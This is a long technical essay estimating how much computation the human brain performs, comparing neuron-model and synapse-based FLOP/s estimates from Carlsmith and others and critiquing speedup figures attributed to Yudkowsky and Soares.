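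Updating a neuron only when it receives a spike does not always reduce the number of updates. A neuron with 10,000 inputs that each fire once a second receives a spike about every 0.1 milliseconds, so the machine would have to update it as often as with short time steps. At the other extreme, a neuron with 1,000 inputs that each fire 0.16 times a second receives a spike about every 6 milliseconds.

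But the machine can do many of these updates in parallel. A spike typically takes about a millisecond to cross a chemical synapse, and at least about 0.2 milliseconds, so everything that will reach a neuron through such synapses in the next 0.2 milliseconds is already on its way. If inputs simply add, the machine can work out their combined effect over that whole interval in a few parallel rounds, however precisely it records their times. One update of 137 nanoseconds for every 0.2 milliseconds would give a speedup of about 1,500. For simple neurons, then, more precise spike times mainly require extra hardware, not ever shorter time steps.

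#### Does the machine have to follow the channels?

The shortcut fails when inputs don't simply add. Many channels in a neuron's membrane open or close depending on the voltage, and the voltage depends on which channels are open. A simulation that includes them has to calculate the voltage, then the state of the channels, then the voltage a moment later. Each step depends on the last, so extra processors can't shorten the sequence much. The steps must be shorter than the fastest changes, and since some spikes are only 0.27 milliseconds wide, even a time step of 0.1 milliseconds is rather coarse.

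Neurons have slow properties too. Buonomano and Merzenich (1995) list several that few network models had included, among them slow excitatory and inhibitory currents and synapses that respond more strongly or more weakly to the second of two spikes in quick succession. They suggest that these properties may help the brain process information that unfolds over tens to hundreds of milliseconds, so a machine that left them out might fail to understand speech. Including them would mainly require more memory. The steps wouldn't need to be shorter, because a property that takes 100 milliseconds to change can be updated at intervals of several milliseconds.

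The case for steps of 0.1 milliseconds depends on the fast channels. If a spike's exact shape affects what the brain computes, a machine has to reproduce it. If only the spike's timing matters, an engineer can replace the fast channels with a rule that fires the neuron at a threshold. Timing alone seems more likely to matter for most long-distance signals, since a spike has roughly the same shape each time it travels down an axon. That assumption is less safe for dendrites, where voltage-dependent channels may do part of the computing.

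#### Can learning wait?

The paper concedes that a brain with fixed wiring couldn't learn. Feldman attributed long-term memory to changes in the strength of connections, because new fibres grow too slowly in adults to account for learning. If he was right, a designer could hard-wire most of the connections and keep only the weights in memory. Fetching the weights from main memory once per update would add about 100 nanoseconds. For a simple neuron with 1,000 inputs, this would raise the update time from 137 to about 240 nanoseconds and cut the speedup by less than half.

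Changing the weights takes more arithmetic. At many synapses, the change depends on whether the receiving neuron fires shortly before or shortly after a spike arrives, so the machine has to store when both cells last fired. But it can pass the signal on with the old weight and calculate the new one while later neurons respond, as long as it finishes before the synapse next uses the weight. Learning therefore adds many operations but probably does little to lengthen the chain of steps that must follow one another.

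These considerations suggest that a very large machine could run roughly a thousand or more times faster than the brain if it reproduces only the timing of each neuron's spikes, and about 100 times faster or less if it simulates the neurons' ion channels in steps of a tenth of a millisecond.

### The hundred-step argument

The calculations so far concern a single neuron, but a person may have a thought only after several neurons have responded in turn. Reaction times limit how many can do so during a quick mental act. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard made this argument well known in a 1982 paper, *Connectionist Models and Their Properties*.

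Feldman and colleagues give a later version. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond. With 5 milliseconds per neuron:

steps in a row = 500 milliseconds / 5 milliseconds = 100

The best AI programs of the time could do only narrower versions of these tasks and needed millions of steps. The brain must therefore work very differently, with huge numbers of neurons active at once and only a short chain of steps from the eye or ear to the answer.

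The figure of 100 steps is rough. Half a second allows 500 steps at 1 millisecond per neuron, and 50 at 10 milliseconds. Some of that time is also taken up by the retina, which needs tens of milliseconds to turn light into neural activity because a chemical process first has to amplify the signal, and by the muscles that produce the answer. Neurons also vary in how quickly they respond. One that is already close to its threshold can respond to new input almost at once, so signals may go back and forth between neighbouring cells several times while slower cells are still charging up. Even with these adjustments, the number of steps is nowhere near a million.

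Feldman used the argument to rule out the idea that the brain works like a conventional computer, in which a processor fetches instructions from a passive memory and carries them out one by one. Such a machine built from neurons would be many orders of magnitude too slow. Danny Hillis, who co-founded the parallel-computing company Thinking Machines in 1983, recalls in Web of Stories' *Neurobiology and fast computing* that computers were then thousands of times too slow for what AI researchers wanted. Most engineers believed that adding processors would bring smaller and smaller gains, because part of any computation is serial. But brains recognise faces quickly despite their slow neurons, so Hillis reasoned that the serial part of such tasks must be small, and that a computer built from many simple processors could do them fast.

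If the brain recognises a picture in 100 steps, and each neuron takes 5 milliseconds, the task takes half a second. A machine that needs 1,000 one-nanosecond operations for each step would finish in 100 microseconds, which is 5,000 times faster. The book's speedup is twice as large because the book allows 10 milliseconds per neuron.

A machine with the same fast parts can lose much of this advantage if it uses a more serial method. A program that needs a million operations in a row takes a millisecond, which is only 500 times faster than a person. With 100 million in a row, it is only five times faster. We can't infer how many steps a different method will need from the number the brain uses.

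Feldman applied the argument only to simple behaviours, so it also doesn't show that all human thought is shallow. At 5 milliseconds each, up to 720,000 neural steps fit into an hour, and later steps can build on earlier results. Someone doing long division follows instructions one at a time, much as a computer does, but takes a second or more on each, which is long enough for at least 200 neural steps.

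Nobody knows how many of those 720,000 steps have to happen in order. Someone looking for a proof may try five approaches one after another, while a machine could try all five at once. But within the approach that works, later lines depend on earlier ones, however much hardware the machine has. A machine that copied the brain neuron by neuron would speed up the hour by the same factor as the half-second, if it had enough hardware to run all the neurons in parallel.

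## Counting the arithmetic at the synapses

A machine of limited size has to get through all the arithmetic behind a spike, not just the longest chain in it. Most attempts to count that arithmetic begin at the synapses, since the brain has at least a thousand times as many synapses as neurons. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOPs per spike through a synapse

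With the lowest and then the highest value he considers plausible for each:

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The high figure is 10,000 times the low one because it uses ten times as many synapses, a firing rate ten times higher and 100 times as much arithmetic per spike. The midpoint, counting in factors of ten, is 10¹⁵. Carlsmith allows a similar range for computing when neurons fire, and thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain.

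A brain-like machine might need less computing power than this count suggests. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross the river but not how few a better engineer would need. A reader's comment on AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a web page that collects published totals, makes a similar point about simulation. Simulating a few large molecules and their surroundings takes far more computing power than simulating a Z80, a simple processor from the 1970s, but that doesn't mean the molecules compute more than the Z80 does.

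### How many spikes reach a synapse

The range for synapses comes from multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Anatomists can't easily check it because synapses are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, visible only under an electron microscope, and start to decay soon after death. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who designs circuits modelled on biology, uses 240 trillion. Henry Markram, known for his detailed brain simulations, uses a quadrillion (10¹⁵).

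Carlsmith bases his firing rate mostly on the brain's energy supply, which suggests an average of 0.1 to 1 spike a second. The experts he interviewed tended to use 1 to 10. If the true average were 10, the high estimate would rise to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second. The top of this range is less likely than the middle because every spike through a synapse uses energy. A brain with 10,000 synapses per neuron may not have enough energy for its neurons to average one spike a second.

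### Why one FLOP may be enough

A program can simulate the effect of a spike by adding the synaptic weight to a number that represents the receiving neuron's voltage. That takes one FLOP, with no multiplication.

In an artificial neural network, each connection usually multiplies a graded number by a weight and adds the result to a total, which takes two FLOPs. Researchers often compare that graded number to a neuron's firing rate. But a real neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so each spike should count as fewer than two FLOPs.

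The count may also be slightly higher. *Brain Efficiency*, a long post on LessWrong, points out that neurons can convey graded values through the timing of their spikes, and that a synapse's response to one spike depends on how recently other spikes arrived. A program that included this would have to adjust the weight before adding it. The post treats each event at a synapse as one multiplication, or at most as several operations, but fewer than ten.

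#### How many bits a synapse holds

A standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers, and a synapse needs nothing like that precision. *n* bits can distinguish 2ⁿ values, so a one-bit synapse would be either weak or strong. Published estimates include:

| Source | What it describes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), citing several studies | Storage per synapse | 0.25 bits, about 1 bit, and 3 to 5 bits |
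| Lahiri and Ganguli (2013) | Distinguishable strengths of a synapse | As few as two, or 1 bit |
| Bartol and colleagues (2015) | Information at each synapse | At least 4.7 bits |
| Koch (1999) | Resolution of a neuron's voltage | 6 to 7 bits |

Bartol's 4.7 bits correspond to about 26 distinguishable strengths. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives the figure as 4.7 distinguishable states, which would be only 2.2 bits.

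An average of 0.25 bits per synapse means that a network of many synapses stores less information than it could if each one held an independent yes or no, not that a synapse has less than one setting.

Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits, or 256 values, would be enough for the additions. Learning may need more precision than applying what was learned, because many small changes have to add up without being lost in rounding. According to *Brain Efficiency*, artificial networks need about 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well, and can run on considerably fewer once trained. So 8 bits seems sensible even for a machine that keeps learning.

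### What could push the count up

When a spike arrives at a synapse, channels open and then close over some milliseconds. Their conductance, the ease with which charge flows through them, rises and falls, and so does the push on the voltage. Adding a weight once ignores this and treats the spike's effect as instantaneous. Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOPs per spike for a response that lasts 20 milliseconds, or two per millisecond.

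A machine probably doesn't need all 40. If many synapses on a neuron have responses of the same shape, and the responses simply add, a program can put all their weights into one running total and calculate how that total fades once per neuron instead of once per synapse. This shortcut doesn't work for synapses whose channels also respond to the local voltage, such as those with NMDA receptors. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarise the conductances fairly easily or leave them out.

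Synapses are also unreliable. When a spike arrives, the chance that a given release site lets out its neurotransmitter ranges from under 10% to over 90%. A program could simulate this in a few operations by drawing a random number and comparing it with that chance. Most neural network models leave the randomness out. Carlsmith guesses that it adds little to the count. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it was still an open question whether the brain controls this randomness in more complicated ways.

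Learning also adds some arithmetic. A simple rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to when the two neurons fire takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per change. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, would roughly double the computation needed to run the network, because it makes a second pass through the same connections. One more elaborate model gives each synapse several linked variables that change at different speeds, so that new memories don't quickly overwrite old ones. Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that this model needs 2 to 30 times as much computation as one with a single variable per synapse.

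The slowest kinds of learning add little to the total. Over two weeks, adult mice lose and regrow only 3 to 5% of the tiny spines on which many synapses sit. Even if each replacement took a million FLOPs, the average would be far below one FLOP per second per synapse. A chemical process that rarely changes a weight but has to keep track of events in between is harder to account for.

#### Updating every synapse at every step

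The largest increase comes from a choice that a programmer can often avoid. If a simulation updates every synapse once a millisecond, it makes

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 1,000 steps per second = 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second

and each update may take several FLOPs. At an average of 0.1 to 1 spike a second, a synapse receives a spike in only one step out of every 1,000 to 10,000. Nearly all the updates therefore deal with synapses at which nothing has arrived.

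A program can instead update a synapse only when it receives a spike. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues did this in a large simulation in 2009, updating the neurons at every step but the synapses only when spikes arrived. Carlsmith assumes that a machine can skip idle synapses in this way, and accepts that his total could be a few factors of ten too low if it can't. Chips for artificial networks often multiply by zero anyway, because they work best on regular blocks of numbers, though some newer chips avoid this. These extra multiplications result from the chip's design, so they are weak evidence of how much arithmetic the brain's work requires.

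#### Is the figure of 100 mostly padding?

Carlsmith chose 100 FLOPs as his high figure because it covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves "some cushion for other things I might be missing". The objection that the figure is mostly padding is fair, because only 40 of the 100 come from a specific calculation, and Carlsmith writes that he isn't sure what Sarpeshkar had in mind.

With 40 in place of 100, the high estimate falls to 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and with ten, the upper limit in *Brain Efficiency*, it falls to 10¹⁶. Padding is harmless in a budget meant to be sufficient, but 10¹⁷ is not a finding that synapses do that much arithmetic.

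### From FLOPs to transistors

Yudkowsky and Soares count 1,000 transistor operations per spike, so comparing synaptic arithmetic with their figure requires converting it to transistors. Engineers commonly use 28 transistors to add one column of binary digits, including the carry, so an 8-bit adder has 8 × 28 = 224 transistors. An adder wide enough to total 10,000 eight-bit weights exactly would need 22 columns, or 616 transistors. A 16-bit floating-point multiplier needs about 5,000 gates, or 20,000 transistors.

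One spike reaches 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, and each needs its own arithmetic:

| Arithmetic per spike through a synapse | Transistors per spike, 1,000 synapses | Transistors per spike, 10,000 synapses |
|---|---|---|
| One 8-bit addition | 224,000 | 2.2 million |
| One 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 20 million | 200 million |
| 100 such multiplications | 2 billion | 20 billion |

These are counts of the transistors involved, so they only approximate the number of switching events. Some transistors don't change state during a given addition, and others switch more than once while the carry settles.

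With 1,000 synapses, even one simple operation at each involves roughly 10⁵ to 10⁷ transistors per spike. If the book's figure of 1,000 were the total number of switches, it would allow only one per synapse, which is too few by a factor of at least a few hundred. If the figure is the length of a chain of switches, this count doesn't affect it.

With one of these totals in it, the book's formula describes a very odd machine, in which each neuron has a single transistor that performs all the switches for the neuron's spikes one after another. The speedup for that machine drops from 10,000 to 45 with 224,000 operations per spike in place of 1,000, and to 0.5, or half human speed, with 20 million.

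### Peak rates and mean rates

The speedup of 45 contains a second mistake. It uses the book's 100 spikes a second, which is far too high for the average amount of work. If the odd machine could share its transistors among all the neurons, only the average would matter:

1,000,000,000 / (1 × 224,000) ≈ 4,500

That result assumes one spike a second. At 0.1 spikes a second, it is 45,000. No real chip would come close to either result, because by the V100 figures given earlier, a chip uses about 200,000 transistor-ticks per FLOP, about 900 times the number of transistors in the adder. Still, the choice of firing rate alone has changed the answer by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

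The same mistake can make the brain's total look too large. Multiplying 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 100 spikes a second and 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. This assumes that every neuron fires that quickly all the time, which the brain's energy supply rules out.

It can also make each spike look too cheap. Suppose someone takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain, a figure that assumes slow average firing, and divides it by 100 billion neurons that each fire 100 times a second:

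10¹⁵ / (10¹¹ × 100) = 100 FLOPs per spike

That figure is too low if a spike reaches at least 1,000 synapses and each synapse needs one FLOP. Dividing by an average rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second instead gives 10,000 to 100,000 FLOPs per spike, or 10 to 100 FLOPs per synapse if the spike reaches 1,000 synapses.

The rate to use depends on whether the simulated neurons share hardware. If each neuron has its own circuit, that circuit has to be fast enough for the neuron's busiest moments, and most of the circuits will be idle most of the time. Arithmetic units shared among millions of neurons can be designed for close to the average rate.

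### Why published totals differ

Most earlier estimates used the same method as Carlsmith, including those by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle in 1989, Bostrom in 1998, Kurzweil in 1999 and the physicist Max Tegmark in 2017. The table lists their inputs separately, as Carlsmith quotes them, and the last column recalculates each total at one spike a second.

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per second at each | Operations per signal | Total per second | Total at 1 signal per second |
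|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁵ |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁴ |
| Tegmark | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |

Before he rounded it to 10¹⁷, Bostrom's total was 250 times Tegmark's. He assumed a firing rate 100 times as high and half as many synapses, and he counted five bits per signal as five operations (100 × 0.5 × 5 = 250). If all the estimates used the same firing rate, the largest total would be only 25 times the smallest. If each signal also counted as one operation, the largest would be ten times the smallest, and the remaining difference would come entirely from the number of synapses.

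Merkle also estimated the total from how much energy a spike uses to travel a given distance and how many synapses it passes on the way. This gave about 2 × 10¹⁵ synaptic operations a second, a fifth of his first figure. As in Lennie's calculation, starting from energy gave a lower number than assuming a firing rate.

Some of the remaining differences come from units or arithmetic errors. In 1996 the nanotechnology writer Robert Freitas estimated 10¹⁴ bits a second, then divided by 64 because supercomputers then worked on 64-bit numbers, and reported about 10¹² FLOP/s. In 1990 the chip designer Carver Mead multiplied 10¹⁶ synapses by ten pulses a second and reported 10¹⁶ instead of 10¹⁷.

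Kurzweil's upper estimate from 2005, 10¹⁹ calculations a second, differs from the rest for a better reason. He allows 1,000 calculations for each spike through a synapse, to cover complicated interactions between inputs in the dendrites. Other authors, including Carlsmith, count that processing as part of the firing decision.

#### Totals from other methods

In 1988 Moravec based his estimate for the brain on the retina instead of counting synapses. He estimated that a computer would need about a billion calculations a second to detect edges and motion as the retina does, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Starting from a task that engineers can program has the advantage of leaving out biological detail that does nothing for vision. But the retina does more than detect edges and motion, and it learns much less than the rest of the brain. Scaling up from recent artificial networks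 that predict the retina's output gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence for a higher total, because those networks may be much larger than the job requires.

At the other extreme, AI Impacts reports totals of up to 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Many of the high figures are for simulating the brain's biology in detail. Sandberg and Bostrom, for example, estimated 10¹⁸ for a network of spiking neurons, 10²² for a simulation of the cells' electrical behaviour and 10²⁵ for one that includes their chemistry. Even the lowest of these is 1,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. Elsewhere, they multiply the number of parts by the operations per part and the number of time steps. With 10¹⁵ synapses, ten FLOPs per synapse at each step and 1,000 steps a second, this would give 10¹⁹.

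AI Impacts also made its own conversion, using a test that measures how many links per second a computer follows while searching a huge random network. If each spike through a synapse counts as following one link, the brain follows 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links per second. In a sample of eight supercomputers, the typical machine performed about 500 FLOP/s for every link per second. At that ratio, the brain would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. This is Carlsmith's formula with roughly 500 FLOPs per spike through a synapse. The 500 reflects how engineers balanced arithmetic against communication in those supercomputers, and we have no particular reason to think a synapse needs that many FLOPs per spike.

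#### The figures in use in 2026

Authors who need a single number still choose one from the middle of these ranges. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) uses Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to estimate how many artificial minds the world's chips could run. He adds that much of the brain is devoted to regulating the body, processing the senses and controlling movement, so the parts that matter for having a mind might need only 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

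Sharma uses 10¹⁶, with a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, to estimate how much machine thinking a civilisation's energy could support. At 10¹⁶, all the power humanity now uses could run the equivalent of two billion brains, or 20 billion with Shiller's figure. Sharma says that counting only the spikes that cross synapses gives the bottom of his range, 10¹⁵. In Carlsmith's version of that count, which assigns one FLOP to each spike crossing a synapse, 10¹⁵ is the top of the range. Neither Shiller nor Sharma made a new count of synapses or spikes, so their agreement to within a factor of ten does not independently support the older estimates.

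## Counting the arithmetic that decides whether a neuron fires

Yudkowsky and Soares leave out the computation that turns a neuron's inputs into spikes. It could matter even though the average neuron has at least 1,000 synapses, because a program may have to do this computation at every time step, while it can skip a synapse until a spike arrives there.

If a neuron has 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second, and each spike takes one FLOP to process, the synapses require 1,000 FLOP/s in total. A program that updates the neuron every millisecond makes 1,000 updates a second, so even one FLOP per update adds another 1,000 FLOP/s.

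### What a simple neuron costs

The integrate-and-fire model treats the whole cell as one leaky store of charge. At each step, the program lets a fixed share of the voltage leak away, adds the new inputs and compares the result with a threshold. If the result is higher, it records a spike and resets the voltage. In a 2004 comparison of neuron models, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich put the simplest version at about 5 FLOPs per millisecond of simulated time, and Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy uses his figures.

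Many real cells behave in ways this model can't reproduce. Some fire quickly when a steady input begins and then slow down, and others wait longer before firing if the input is weak. Izhikevich's own model reproduces such behaviour by adding a second variable, u, which holds the voltage v back after a spike:

change in v per millisecond = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + input

change in u per millisecond = a × (b × v − u)

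When v reaches 30 millivolts, the program records a spike, resets v to a value c and adds d to u. Different choices of a, b, c and d give different types of cell. Simulating one millisecond with this model takes 13 FLOPs.

The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic of neuroscience, follows the ion channels themselves:

C × (rate of change of V) = input − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃)

C is the membrane's capacitance and V its voltage. The last three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the maximum conductance for its current, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops. The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. They change at rates that depend on the voltage, and calculating those rates requires exponentials. Izhikevich counts ten FLOPs per exponential and arrives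 at 120 FLOPs per 0.1-millisecond step.

| Model | FLOPs per millisecond | FLOPs per spike at 1 spike a second | FLOPs per spike at 100 spikes a second | FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 5,000 | 50 | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 13,000 | 130 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1,200 | 1.2 million | 12,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |

The models use fewer FLOPs per spike at 100 spikes a second only because the same updates are spread over more spikes. At one FLOP per synapse, a spike takes 1,000 to 10,000 FLOPs to process when it reaches its targets. For a neuron that fires once a second, Izhikevich's model needs somewhat more FLOPs than the synapses do, and the Hodgkin–Huxley model needs at least 120 times as many as the synapses.

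Carlsmith estimates that computing when all the brain's neurons fire would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The low figure is based on one very simple operation, like those in artificial neural networks, per neuron every 10 milliseconds. The high figure is enough to run a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron, which he thinks includes more detail than the brain's abilities depend on.

A program might not have to calculate at every time step whether a neuron fires. Sarpeshkar's estimate allows 1,200 FLOPs per spike, enough to run the Hodgkin–Huxley model for one millisecond each time the neuron fires rather than continuously. The computer scientist Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over several steps and then calculate all its output spikes for that period at once.

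Shorter steps can also make a simple model require a lot of computation. Hansel and colleagues found in 1998 that, with standard methods of calculation, large networks of integrate-and-fire neurons could need steps as short as 0.001 milliseconds to synchronise correctly. At 5 FLOPs per step, that would be 5,000 FLOPs per millisecond, four times as many as for Hodgkin–Huxley. But the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith typically uses steps of one millisecond, and his simulated networks can recognise handwritten digits.

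### How well simple models predict real spikes

The cheap models are only useful if they fire when a real neuron would. Carlsmith collected tests of many models, including these:

| Test | Model | Neuron it had to predict | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brette and Gerstner (2005) | Integrate-and-fire with adaptation | A detailed simulated neuron | Noisy synaptic conductances | 96% of spikes, to within 2 milliseconds |
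| Gerstner and Naud (2009) | Integrate-and-fire with a moving threshold | Real neurons outside the body | Random current | 59.6% of a pyramidal cell's spikes, 81.6% of an interneuron's |
| Gerstner and Naud (2009) | Threshold model | A neuron in a living animal's visual pathway | Visual stimulation | 90.5% of spiking activity |
| Naud and colleagues (2014) | Two linked compartments | Real pyramidal cells outside the body | Noisy current into the cell body and a dendrite | 50% of spikes coincided, or 72% after allowing for the cells' own variability |
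| Song and colleagues (2007) | Statistical model with many inputs and outputs | Neurons in the hippocampus of rats doing a memory task | Recorded incoming spikes | About 95% accuracy |

A real neuron given the same input twice doesn't fire at exactly the same moments, so no model can predict every spike. Naud and colleagues therefore divided their 50% score by the rate at which the cell's own spikes coincided from one trial to the next, which gives a fairer score of 72%.

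These results are encouraging but hard to apply to the whole brain. Experimenters often inject current directly into the cell body, which bypasses whatever the dendrites do. Tissue removed from the brain also lacks most of a living brain's background activity. The 96% figure only shows that a simple model can replace a detailed one, which may itself be wrong. Percentages that measure different things also can't be compared. For example, if a neuron fires once a second, a model that never predicts a spike is right in 99.9% of milliseconds.

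Nobody knows how accurate a model has to be, because neuroscientists don't know what job most neurons do. One of the few exceptions is a circuit of about 30 neurons in a crab's stomach that produces the rhythm driving the stomach's muscles. Hodgkin–Huxley models with one compartment per cell reproduce this rhythm well. But Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, told Carlsmith that most models fail to reproduce the circuit's smooth changes between modes of operation.

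Predicting every spike perfectly is probably unnecessary. In 2007, Izhikevich and Edelman changed one spike among millions in a large simulation, and within half a second the whole network was firing in a different pattern. Noise in real neurons shifts spikes all the time, yet people still think coherently, so the brain must work despite many small errors in individual spikes.

### What dendrites might add

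All the arithmetic counts in the first table are for a neuron without separate dendrites. In real dendrites, signals that arrive close together can strengthen or weaken one another, and a branch can produce local spikes that never reach the cell body. Moore and colleagues recorded dendrites in living animals in 2017 and found five to ten times as many spikes there as in the cell bodies. Spikes use a lot of energy, so the dendritic spikes probably benefit the brain in some way.

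Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the extra computation should still be small. On his account, each branch adds up its inputs, puts the total through a non-linear function (one whose output isn't simply proportional to its input), and passes the result towards the cell body. Because dendrites form a tree, they can't have more points where branches combine signals than they have inputs.

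Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing one FLOP per addition and ten per non-linear function:

no branches: 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs

ten branches: 10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOPs

Ten branches add only 11% to the number of FLOPs. Even with a separate branch for every input, the increase would be 11,000 FLOPs, about 11 times the original total.

The argument depends on the program handling all 1,000 inputs at every step. A program that handles only the spikes that arrive needs less computation, but the branches then make up a much larger share of it. If each of the 1,000 inputs spikes once a second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond, and handling it takes one FLOP. If the program also has to update 100 branches every millisecond, at 11 FLOPs each, that adds 1,100 FLOPs.

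Skipping the idle branches might not help much. Many synapses have NMDA receptors, which let current through for tens of milliseconds after a spike, and let more through if the voltage nearby is already raised. In the detailed model described below, this current fades with a time constant of 70 milliseconds. A branch with ten inputs receives a spike about every 100 milliseconds, so if spikes arrive at random, about half of the branches will have received one in the last 70 milliseconds, and the program would still have to update them.

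### One neuron as a seven-layer network

Much higher estimates come from an attempt to imitate a single neuron with an artificial network. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) reprints the study, which Beniaguev carried out with Idan Segev and Michael London and published in 2021. They started from a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex. The model divides the cell into 639 segments and includes a dozen kinds of ion channel. Each segment has one excitatory and one inhibitory input. Across the cell, these inputs represent about 10,000 synapses.

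The researchers fed the simulated cell random spikes for more than 200 hours of simulated time. They then trained artificial networks to predict, from the incoming spikes alone, whether the cell would fire in each millisecond. They scored each network by how often it gave a higher probability of firing to a millisecond in which the cell fired than to one in which it didn't, and counted a score of 0.991 or more as a good match.

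They trained 137 networks of different sizes. Modeling the simulated cell with NMDA receptors required five to eight layers. The network they describe most fully has seven layers of 128 units and uses the last 153 milliseconds of input. It scored 0.9911, compared with 0.977 for the best network with one layer, and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage.

The researchers then removed the NMDA receptors and raised the input rate so that the cell fired as often as before. A network with one layer of 128 units, using 43 milliseconds of input, scored 0.9913. The receptors make the task harder because they make a spike's effect depend on activity at neighbouring synapses over the previous tens of milliseconds. The remaining excitatory currents fade within a few milliseconds and lack the NMDA receptors' dependence on voltage.

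Carlsmith estimated the cost of the seven-layer network by counting multiply-adds, each of which is one multiplication and one addition:

first layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 time steps × 128 units ≈ 5.7 million

next six layers: 6 × 128 units × 35 time steps × 128 units ≈ 3.4 million

He rounds the total to 10 million per millisecond. At two FLOPs each, that comes to 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one neuron and 2 × 10²¹ for the brain's 100 billion neurons, which would be 20,000 times the high estimate for its synapses. Even if the neuron fired 100 times a second, each spike would require 200 million FLOPs.

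#### Why the figure is probably too high

Beniaguev and colleagues call the network's size an upper bound, because a smaller one might do the same job. They tried only two types of network, and in both, each unit can receive signals from every unit in the previous layer, whereas a dendritic branch connects only to its neighbours on the tree. If each of the 639 segments needed just one non-linear function and one addition to pass on the result, the tree argument would give 639 × 11 + 1,278 ≈ 8,300 FLOPs per millisecond. This count is about 2,400 times smaller than the network's, but it leaves out the slow changes in the NMDA channels and any signals travelling back up the branches.

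The detailed simulation may not need more arithmetic than the network. At 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond for each segment, 639 segments need about 770,000 FLOPs per millisecond. Hodgkin–Huxley has two kinds of gated channel and the detailed model has twelve, so multiplying by six gives roughly 4.6 million, compared with 20 million for the network. If the simulation used time steps a quarter as long, the two would be about equal. Beniaguev and colleagues report that the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation, but part of that gain came from running it on graphics processors. By this rough count, little or none of it came from doing less arithmetic.

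Multiplying by 100 billion also assumes that every neuron is as complicated as a large pyramidal cell. According to Carlsmith, about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small cells with relatively few synapses. Counting only the other 20% reduces the total to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

But a closer match could require a larger network. The simulated cell fires about once a second, so it is silent in about 999 out of every 1,000 milliseconds. At the setting the researchers used to turn probabilities into spikes, the network predicted a spike in 0.2% of those silent milliseconds, or about two false alarms for every real spike. Some of these may be real spikes predicted a millisecond early or late, which would hardly matter. Even so, a score of 0.991 doesn't mean the network reproduced the cell's spikes almost perfectly.

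A large network's success at imitating a neuron also doesn't show that the neuron can do everything the network can. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues propose to test their idea by training such a network on a useful task, like recognising handwritten digits, then finding an arrangement of synapses that makes the detailed neuron model do the same task. Christiano is very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could do this.

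#### Smaller substitutes

Later researchers have tried to imitate a neuron with less computation. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model built more like a cortical neuron should match the detailed cell with far fewer parameters than the millions in the earlier network. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses networks of these model neurons and describes how they work. Each neuron has a set of memory units that decay at different fixed rates. At every time step, a small artificial network combines the new input with the memories and updates them. Unlike the seven-layer network, the neuron therefore doesn't have to reprocess a long stretch of past input every millisecond.

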